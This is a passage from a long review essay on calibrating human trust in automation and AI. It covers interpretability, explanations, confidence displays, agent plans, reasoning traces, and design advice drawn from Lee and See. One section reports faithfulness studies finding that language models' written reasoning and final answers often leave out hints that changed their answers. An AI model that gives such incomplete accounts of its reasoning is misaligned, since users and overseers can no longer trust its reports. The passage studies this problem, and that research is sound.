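2. A large learned model has no short, readable procedure for anyone to understand.
3. So trust in its process is either unavailable or must rest on something else.

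The first premise is stronger than anything Lee and See wrote. They expected understanding to encourage trust but did not require it, and they allowed that people could infer process from purpose and performance. To understand the process well enough, a person needs only some idea of where the method stops working. Helen has never seen the code in her cruise control, but she knows when to brake for herself because she knows that it ignores stationary objects.

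The second premise needs a definition of being unable to understand a procedure. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. She may have no access to the steps, or she may have access but too little time to check them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. An engineer who knows a processor's circuits could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but Helen could not. A process is essentially opaque if no human being could account for every step.

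By that standard, most scientific computing is opaque too, including ordinary simulations. Julian Newman objected that well-designed software need not be, because engineers build it in modules and can trace an error to one of them. Durán and Formanek replied that good software design also hides details on purpose. Even if Newman is right about ordinary software, his remedy wouldn't work for a large learned model, because training adjusts billions of numbers without sorting them into labelled parts. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number, but checking them is difficult. The second premise looks sound for now, and the argument depends on what the "something else" might be.

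### Models small enough to read

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a model that people can read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some people had a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half saw the multipliers, and the rest saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

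In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had evidently understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although most would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the formula showed the cause of the error. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

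Understanding an algorithm is thus different from judging whether it suits the situation, and these participants managed only the first. The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted them. When people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

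A readable formula fully counts as process evidence because it is the procedure. It isn't much use to Helen, though, because nobody has a two-feature formula for reading leases.

### Explaining one prediction

When a model is too large to read, software can try to explain a single output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of LIME, a method that fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around one case. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

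LIME produces the list by altering the input in many small ways and recording how the prediction changes, without using any information about the large model's internal workings. The list is therefore a summary of performance on slightly different patients, from which the doctor can infer something about process. The inference can be valuable, since a list headed by the patient's postcode would be a good reason to distrust the prediction. But the small model is an approximation, and it may be a poor one for a patient with different symptoms.

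Other methods use the model's internal calculations. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, a heat map marked the parts of each image that had most influenced the score. A viewer could tell from the map whether the score depended on the mole or the surrounding skin, but not which features of the mole mattered.

People may not use the details in an explanation even when they have them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence and did not weigh what each one contained. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. This is closer to Lee and See's analogical route than to an assessment of process, because people respond to the explanation much as they would to an engineer's title.

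### Confidence scores and documentation

A confidence score predicts performance. If an assistant attaches "90 per cent" to its answer about the lease, Helen learns how often such answers should be right, but not how the assistant produced this one. Even if the score is accurate, she has the same problem Martin had with his pages, because the wrong answers are marked "90 per cent" just like the right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but their decisions no more accurate.

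Ventura and colleagues also showed people a less common measure, a reliability score that compared the network's internal response to a new image, layer by layer, with its responses to the training images. A low score meant that the new image was unlike the training images. The cues sometimes conflicted. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a heat map that largely matched an expert's outline of the lesion, but its reliability score was 11.

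The reliability score helps show whether the method suits the case, so it is limited evidence about process. It is still an indirect guide to whether the network is correct, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

Developers use standard forms called model cards and datasheets to describe a system's data, tests, intended uses and known limits. The test results are evidence of performance, and the intended uses concern purpose. An account of the training concerns the process that made the model, but it doesn't show how the model reached a particular answer.

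The list of limits is probably the most useful part. Ventura and colleagues told one group that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output. Like Helen's fact about stationary objects, this warning describes when the method fails without explaining how it works. It was the only introductory information that reliably affected calibration case by case, though only slightly. Developers also have to test for such limits and publish them. Ventura and colleagues cite a review of skin-checking apps that found little validation and patchy disclosure.

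### A plan to read in advance

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, and it can write out its steps before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated errands, such as paying off a credit card and arranging a trip to Japan. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws. For each errand, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

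On average, about 87 per cent of the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted the perfect plans, and about 87 per cent trusted the flawed ones. The flawed plans all belonged to errands that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so any effect of risk should have made participants warier. He and colleagues think participants trusted the plans because all of them were plausible, with a clear structure and most of what the user had asked for.

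One easily missed flaw was a step that combined the two currency exchanges the user wanted. The agent performed only one action per step, so it left out one of the exchanges, and no unedited plan succeeded. Nothing in the plan was false, so to find the flaw, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions, a fact about process that the plan didn't contain. Among people who could edit the plan, at most 13 per cent of attempts succeeded.

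He and colleagues examined 717 attempts that had a perfect plan, and 235 of them, about a third, still failed. In roughly half of the failures the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in nearly all the rest it did not produce a usable action. For the trip to Japan, it often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate on that task from about 5 to about 22 per cent, but did not improve the calibration of their trust. Editing made plans that were already perfect slightly worse.

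The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long surpassed, so its failure rate is weak evidence about agents today. The finding that readers trusted good and bad plans equally is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the readers. A plan is evidence of the agent's process only to the extent that the agent follows it, and readers have to check that by comparing the plan with what the agent does.

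### Reasoning written out in sentences

Many language models now generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of it. To a reader, the trace looks much like the readable procedure that, according to the second premise, doesn't exist.

Showing a model's reasoning changes what people do. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made a decision alone, saw a language model's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw brief reasoning and a third saw longer reasoning. For the first 20 candidates, the people and the AI had the same information, which was each candidate's scores for education and experience. For the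 other 20, the people also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The experimenters told them the AI didn't have this score.

In those later rounds, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time without reasoning, 81.3 per cent with the brief version and 81.7 per cent with the longer one. The extra score improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 and 15.0 points with it. These differences are modest, and the gains with reasoning may be smaller partly because displayed reasoning had already helped people slightly when they and the AI had the same information. Even so, participants knew the most important fact about the AI's process, that it left out the factor that mattered most, and a fluent account of the other two made them act on that fact less.

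Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice bad reasoning. They planted errors in an AI's written judgements about moral situations and gave each of 800 people a single example. When the text contradicted itself, 69 per cent of readers reported an error. The figure was 66 per cent when the text included invented details, but only 39 per cent when it skipped a necessary step. When the reasoning was sound, 16 per cent still reported an error. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors but barely changed their trust.

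Park and colleagues stress that trust correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with the AI's verdict, and conclude that people who accept the verdict don't examine the reasoning. But trust also depended on the quality of the reasoning, averaging 3.23 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and 2.33 when it was contradictory. People who reported an error tended to trust the AI less. Readers can apparently catch mistakes in written reasoning, but they are much worse at noticing omissions, which is a serious weakness if the text leaves out something that influenced the answer.

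Palod and colleagues gave 125 people eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. The groups differed in what came with the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for seeing how the AI got there |
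|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That description better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

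People rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. But a different model wrote that argument after being given the answer, so it could not have been a record of R1's computation. Readers' sense that they have followed a machine's process is therefore weak evidence that they have.

### Whether the text matches the computation

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. To test this, they often ask the model a question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

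Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A separate keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The final answers may instead omit the hint just because they are short, but either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, since Young found in related work that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

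A reasoning trace that mentions every influence could still mislead a reader about which steps affected later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed the text and observed the effect to establish which step had influenced a later one, then asked people to identify that step. People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

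Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, put a number on the importance of a step. They had a model finish the same problem many times, starting just before the step and again just after it. If V is the share of runs that reach the original answer without the step and Q is the share that reach it with the step, the importance of the step is:

A = Q − V

In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake read almost alike. The first had an importance of zero, while the second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the share from 52 to 94 per cent, an importance of 0.42. When other AI models tried to identify the important steps from the text alone, the more capable ones beat a crude baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. The experiments covered small models and no human readers, though the result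 agrees with what Levy and colleagues found in people.

Du and colleagues also found that when a model reasoned at length, 61 per cent of its solutions were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, compared with 24 per cent otherwise. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began writing. That doesn't follow, because every run from the first step included all the reasoning the model then wrote. The figure shows that most attempts at those problems would have worked, but the writing may have been essential to each of them.

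According to earlier work that Du and colleagues cite, a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. The trace of a long calculation is therefore better evidence about the model's process than the trace for a question it could have answered immediately.

Helen can also test a trace herself. If the assistant's reasoning cites clause 12 of her lease as decisive, she can delete the clause and ask again. If the answer and its stated grounds don't change accordingly, the clause wasn't decisive. *Position* (2026) describes a formal version of this test, which changes the factors cited as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The test uses evidence about performance to check a claim about process. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the written reasoning with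 the model's internal states as it generates the text. Of these methods, this one comes closest to inspecting the process, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

Helen could instead ignore the process and check the answer against its sources, though a link to the lease helps only if she reads the clause. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each of an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence for it. They trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface (p = 0.015), but there was no detectable change in how much they relied on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could raise trust even when they gave little support.

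### Reliable without being understood

Durán and Formanek think it is a mistake to demand that people understand how a computer reaches its result. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing the result if a reliable method produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. The idea comes from a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, as sight did long before anyone understood the retina.

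Reliability then needs its own evidence. For computer simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the method's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Verification checks the program against its mathematics, and validation checks its results against the world. Robustness analysis checks whether results hold when the assumptions change. Durán's 2025 chapter extends this view to machine learning, where his indicators of reliability include an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and its acceptance by a competent community.

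This theory is about when trust is justified, whereas Lee and See were describing how people come to trust. But if the theory is correct, the conclusion of the opening argument is much weaker, because Helen could have no process trust and still be right to believe her assistant.

In Lee and See's terms, computational reliabilism bases trust on more than performance, as Durán's main example shows. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to classify people in ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of the chance that a network ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's, though Durán reads the score as being right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result reflected some real pattern in the photographs, though not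 necessarily one to do with crime.

Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of facial traits, however accurate the network is. That is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time. To exclude the network, he has to appeal to scientific standards and knowledge of the subject, such as the absence of any good reason to think that faces reveal crimes. This amounts to judging that the method doesn't suit the task, which is half of what Lee and See mean by process. Under computational reliabilism, people still have to judge whether an algorithm is fit for the purpose, even though they don't have to follow its steps.

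The harder objection is that reliability in testing may not carry over to new situations. The formula for flats explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices but still made a large error on a flat with three bathrooms. Ventura and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which skin-cancer classifiers matched or beat non-specialist doctors on carefully chosen test images, but their performance varied considerably between datasets and settings. Durán himself wonders in a footnote whether the face classifier would hold up on a larger and more diverse set of photographs.

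He can answer by treating reliability as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do across an appropriate range of cases. He prefers this view in the 2025 chapter, although *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes his view as frequentist, which would make reliability a matter of past results. On the propensity view, a failure outside the appropriate range doesn't count against the algorithm. But the user then has to know whether her case falls inside that range, and she can't learn this from an overall test score. Helen could tell that a stationary queue was outside her cruise control's range because she knew a little about the radar.

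She has less evidence for trusting the assistant with the lease. Its maker may publish an excellent score on legal questions, but those questions may have come from another country, or from standard contracts without the paragraph her landlord added by hand. Unless the maker can say what kinds of lease the tests covered, the score gives her little reason to skip the solicitor.

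## Design guidelines for automation that can be trusted appropriately

Much of Lee and See's practical advice is about giving people like Helen the information they need to judge when a machine's record applies to their own case. Near the end of their 2004 review, they make 16 recommendations for designing automation, evaluating it and training people to use it, so that people's trust matches what the automation can do. They derived the recommendations from their model, and researchers have since tested several of them on pilots, drivers and people supervising robots, with mixed results.

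### Appropriate trust, not greater trust

The first recommendation is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. If people already trust a machine more than its capability justifies, a design that raises their trust makes this overtrust worse.

Trust is often easy to raise with features that do not improve accuracy. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its response speed, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. Readers found a research article more trustworthy when it appeared beside a formal photograph of its author, and less so when the photograph was informal. Pilots became more likely to follow a decision aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

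A seemingly superficial feature such as brightness can help people decide what to trust if it varies with reliability. In a 1996 experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, brightness showed how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. A photograph that looks the same whatever the machine can do may happen to move someone's trust closer to the right level, but it can't help them tell good output from bad.

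The rule also changes what counts as a successful design. By Lee and See's standard, a redesign is an improvement if it leads people to stop using a product for a task it does badly. A company that measures success by how many people use its product, however, will welcome anything that raises trust.

### The recommendations and the model

Lee and See arrange their recommendations in three groups. They don't match each one to a part of the model, but most of the matches are fairly clear:

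| Group | Recommendation | Part of the model it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Make automation trustable | Aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust | Calibration |
| | Show past performance | Performance |
| | Show intermediate results in a form operators can follow | Process |
| | Simplify the algorithms and operation | Process |
| | Show the purpose, design basis and range of uses, in terms of the user's goals | Purpose |
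| | Train people in its expected reliability, mechanisms and intended use | All three bases |
| | Evaluate humanlike features carefully | Analogical and affective routes |
| Relate context to capability | Help people judge whether the situation suits the automation | Temporal specificity |
| | Show how past performance depends on the situation | Performance and resolution |
| | Consider whether trust is relevant, and give automation the final say in some urgent decisions | The limits of the model |
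| | Evaluate calibration, resolution and specificity | How well trust fits capability |
| | Train people in how situations affect capability | Temporal specificity |
| Consider culture, organisation and teams | Consider what people learn about the automation indirectly, through their organisation | Analogical route |
| | Allow for individual and cultural differences in evaluations | Context around the loop |
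| | Use training to correct culturally based expectations | Initial trust |
| | Take gossip into account in training and retraining | Reputation |

The advice on urgent decisions is unusual because it takes away the operator's choice about whether to rely on the machine. If nobody has time to make that judgment, better-calibrated trust won't help, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the machine should act alone.

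In 2004, some evidence supported the second group. Lee and See describe research in which training led air traffic controllers to trust a decision aid more in situations where it was more reliable. In another study, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. The third group has the weakest support, because it rests largely on research about trust between people.

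### Trustworthy and trustable

Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable if it helps people trust it to the right degree. These goals can conflict, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. Since the outcome depends on the person as well as the machine, they suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better.

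Suppose, for example, that a hospital is choosing between two tools that flag suspicious chest X-rays. Next year, 100 of its chest X-rays will show a lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. The complex tool would find 90 of these, and its ten misses would follow no recognisable pattern. The simple tool would find 80, but all 20 misses would be in X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, which make up a fifth of the X-rays it leaves unflagged. Nadia, the radiologist, has time to recheck a fifth of the unflagged X-rays, and when she rechecks one with a nodule, she finds it nine times in ten.

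With the complex tool, Nadia has to choose at random which X-rays to recheck. The fifth she rechecks will contain about two of the ten nodules the tool missed, and she will find 1.8 of them on average, bringing the total to just under 92. With the simple tool, she rechecks the bedside X-rays and finds 18 of the 20 missed nodules, bringing the total to 98.

The simple tool gives the better joint result when she has time to recheck between about 12 and 89 per cent of the unflagged X-rays. The complex tool gives the better result if she can recheck none of them (90 against 80) or all of them (99 against 98).

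Knowing where the tool fails helps Nadia, and a simple method is only one way to give her that knowledge. The makers of the complex tool might find a pattern in its misses through more testing and tell her about it. Lee and See left open how far good displays and training could remove the conflict. A simple method also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its errors, as the experiments on flat prices showed.

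### Showing confidence as it changes

A pilot can't tell from an aid's overall reliability whether to follow a particular piece of its advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with an aid, based on a neural network, that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest could also see its confidence level at each moment.

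The pilots who saw updates of the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Because the comparison group already had an overall figure, the benefit came from showing how the aid's confidence varied, which is good support for Lee and See's second group of recommendations. Whether trust was responsible for the safer flying is less clear, because the confidence display may have helped pilots diagnose the icing whatever they thought of the aid.

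Similar displays have not always worked. Fröhlich and colleagues describe one study in which confidence cues did not improve the detection of objects by sonar, and another in which reliability information made people more aware of an automated system but did not significantly affect their trust. In a third, people using a phone that filled in forms automatically took slightly longer and made more errors when it showed reliability indicators.

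One possible explanation is that a low confidence figure helps only people who have another way to decide. A pilot can try a response and see whether the aircraft recovers, but a sonar operator listening to a faint signal may have nothing better than the aid. But the studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation across them. The figure also has to be accurate, since a network that reports high confidence when it is wrong will mislead the people who attend most closely to the figure.

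Fröhlich and colleagues had ten experts in digital construction tools try two versions of a planning aid for a building renovation. When the aid showed how reliable its predictions were, the experts tended to be more willing to make preliminary decisions, and they adjusted their confidence to the reliability shown. They also wanted full access to the underlying information. Fröhlich and colleagues recommend combining a simple signal, such as a traffic light, with more detailed levels and an explanation. That seems sensible, but ten people using a tool for the first time can't show whether the combination leads to better decisions.

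Displaying cues permanently may not be best either. Fröhlich and colleagues cite work by Okamura and Yamada suggesting that cues can be more effective if they appear only when a person's trust seems wrong.

### Making the limits of cruise control visible

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tried to show drivers when a system like Helen's was reaching its limits. They cite an earlier experiment in which drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to intervene because they believed the cruise control could handle it.

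Their display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. It moved down as the gap to the car in front shrank, grew taller as a collision came closer and widened with the difference in speed. The shape was a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the driver was catching up, and a trapezium when the car in front was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the system's braking limit, about a third of the car's full braking power. In rain, which weakened the radar, the yellow faded towards grey, and the shape froze whenever the sensor lost the car in front.

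Twenty-four drivers used a simulator, half with the display and half without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two by hand and two with cruise control that they could switch on or off. In heavy traffic the car in front sometimes braked too hard for the system to keep its distance. Drivers with the display then braked sooner and more often, and had no collisions, while those without it had five.

Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.025), but with so few collisions their test is only approximate. If each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16. This calculation assumes the collisions were independent, but one careless driver could have caused several. The braking times are better evidence. Drivers without the display took longer to respond as the failures became more serious, while drivers with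 it responded about equally fast to all failures.

The display made no detectable difference to how drivers responded to sensor failures in rain. Most had already switched the cruise control off, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse. The design may also have contributed, because the fading colour made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen. The display had no clear overall effect on how safely drivers took over, either. In rain and traffic combined, 38 of 87 interventions were safe with the display and 27 of 76 without it.

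Drivers in the study also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants. In rain, those with the continuous display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. These results are evidence against the common objection that continuous displays distract drivers.

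Seppelt and Lee did not measure trust, so their results show only that a display can change reliance. They think the experiment may underestimate the display's benefit on real roads, because each drive with cruise control could include 44 failures, and people pay less attention to automation that seldom fails. But drivers who seldom see a failure may also stop looking at the display. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues warn in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems* that designers can't anticipate how drivers will respond to such displays, which is a good reason to test each one.

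### Showing an agent's reasoning

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest test of Lee and See's advice to show intermediate results. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second-best alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information such as the commander's intentions.

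Every participant worked with three versions of the display. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram. The third also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Performance and trust rose with the amount of information, while workload and response times did not.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports that when the agent's first choice was right, participants accepted it 87 per cent of the time with the reasons, about 11 points more than without them. Adding uncertainty raised the figure only to 89 per cent. Trust ratings, however, rose only when the display included uncertainty. The reasons therefore improved decisions without a detectable rise in trust, which is consistent with Lee and See's first rule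 but makes it doubtful that trust produced the improvement.

More information can also do harm. Bhaskara describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people planned routes with an agent's help. In one, the agent recommended a new route and gave dense fog as the reason. A fuller version included the age of the fog report, which seems to have left people unsure how to interpret it. In two of Wright's studies, some form of extra information made performance worse.

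The effect on trust is also inconsistent. Selkowitz and colleagues found that information about an agent's reasoning raised trust, but adding information about uncertainty didn't raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which Selkowitz co-wrote, likewise reports no further increase in trust from information about uncertainty.

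van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally beneficial effect of making an agent's workings visible. The benefit was most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, and it did not usually cost them extra mental effort. Results varied with the task, the agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

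Recent experiments with language models support the advice less. In the 2025 hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants had important information that the AI lacked, as in Mercado's missions, but seeing the AI's reasoning made them use that information less. The format may explain the difference. Mercado's display laid out the factors behind two competing plans, which could make a missing factor easier to notice, whereas the hiring managers read fluent prose supporting one recommendation. An experiment that gave the same reasons in both formats could test this.

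Warnings about context may not help much either, since the one about altered images in the skin-lesion study had only a slight effect.

### What railway signallers understood

Most of this research uses simulators and people new to the automation. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) instead observed 21 British railway signallers who had each used the same automatic system for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can overrule it at any time, but it doesn't show them which route it will set next.

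A researcher watched signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. The share of time signallers spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, even though those who worked at the same desk had nearly identical traffic. Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened more than others at the same desk with those who intervened less.

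Those who intervened little were more likely to say they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ in their ratings of its competence, and they differed on only one statement about its reliability. Balfe and colleagues concluded that, in contrast to laboratory findings, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence for real safety-critical systems.

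The study supports the advice to explain a system's mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence on how understanding compares with reliability. Laboratory experimenters change how reliable the automation is, whereas these signallers all used the same system and agreed that it performed well under normal conditions. Differences in its competence could therefore explain little of the variation in their behaviour. Their understanding of the system varied more.

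The groups were also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity takes 57 tests, and about three would reach significance by chance. Nine did, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single result could be a fluke. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who rarely needs to correct a system may conclude that she understands it.

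No one checked whether the interventions were right, either. Signallers who found the system easy to understand also spent more time on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading. They may have known when it was safe to look away, or they may have been complacent. A researcher would have to test their understanding and record what they missed to tell which.

The study also provides some evidence about the organisational influences in Lee and See's third group. Balfe and colleagues chose one signalling centre because its staff reportedly used the automation little, and another because its staff reportedly used it a lot. Signallers at one desk in the second centre intervened only 4 per cent of the time, but those at the other intervened 13 per cent of the time, more than at either desk in the first centre. A centre's reputation was therefore a poor guide to what its signallers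 did, although differences in track and traffic make the centres hard to compare.

### Humanlike features

Lee and See advise designers to evaluate humanlike features carefully, particularly speech that turns a machine into a conversational partner. They worry that people will credit the machine with other human qualities and so expect too much of it. A person who can discuss an X-ray fluently has usually studied medicine and would mention an obvious fracture even if asked about a nodule. Software that talks just as well may lack medical training and may not mention the fracture.

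Lee and See's discussion of speech shows how easily a designer can lose sight of the first rule. They write that, to maximise trust, designers should choose a speaking rate and intonation that suit the user's personality and the content. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a system more when its voice was synthetic throughout than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. Both points are about raising trust, and neither would help anyone decide whether to accept a particular answer. A more useful suggestion is to vary how synthetic the voice sounds, so that an artificial tone reminds listeners to be careful, though Lee and See offer no test of this idea.

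Wording also matters because people may follow a spoken command that they would have questioned if it had been presented as information. "Order a CT scan" and "possible nodule, upper left lung" could come from the same calculation, but the second makes it easier for the doctor to disagree.

Faces create a similar risk. Lucas and colleagues describe research in which smiles and "baby faces" made people seem more honest. If the effect carries over to machines, a designer could make a tool seem sincere by giving it a friendly face, without making it more accurate. People also don't always work better with likeable machines. In one experiment, participants thought robots that both gave and asked for information were more animate, likeable and intelligent than less interactive robots, but they missed more targets when working with the more interactive ones.

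Human-like features are still appropriate in some machines. Speech can be the best way to reach someone who has to keep their eyes on a task, and an AI assistant has to use language to do its job. Designers can test a feature by comparing how often people accept correct and incorrect outputs with and without it. If a warm voice makes people accept both more often, it has raised their trust without helping them tell the two apart.

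### A tool that flags suspicious scans

Suppose Nadia's hospital buys a third tool for finding lung nodules, more capable at the bedside than the simple one. Its designers follow Lee and See's advice and show her its record by type of X-ray. The figures, which are again invented, come from the hospital's own cases last year:

| | Standing X-rays | Bedside X-rays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules the tool flagged | 46 of 50 (92%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 58 of 70 (83%) |
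| Clear X-rays it wrongly flagged | 57 of 950 (6%) | 76 of 380 (20%) | 133 of 1,330 (10%) |
| Flags that were right | 46 of 103 (45%) | 12 of 88 (14%) | 58 of 191 (30%) |
| Unflagged X-rays with a nodule | 4 of 897 (1 in 224) | 8 of 312 (1 in 39) | 12 of 1,209 (1 in 101) |

The last column would mislead her about both kinds of X-ray. A flag is right nearly half the time on a standing X-ray, but about one time in seven on a bedside X-ray. An unflagged bedside X-ray is nearly six times as likely to contain a nodule as an unflagged standing one. So the screen should show the figures for the type of X-ray she has opened.

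The table should show the counts as well as the percentages, because with only 20 bedside nodules, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. The table probably also understates the misses, since the hospital learns of a missed nodule only if someone finds it later. A date and software version would show when the record describes an older version of the tool.

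To show its process, the tool outlines the suspicious area, gives its measured size and reports whether the image passed a quality check. The outline shows where the tool found something but not why, a common limit of explanations for learned models. A short description explains that the tool analyzes one image at a time, without earlier X-rays or medical notes, and often misses nodules hidden behind the heart. Nadia therefore has good grounds to overrule the flag if earlier X-rays show that the spot hasn't changed in ten years.

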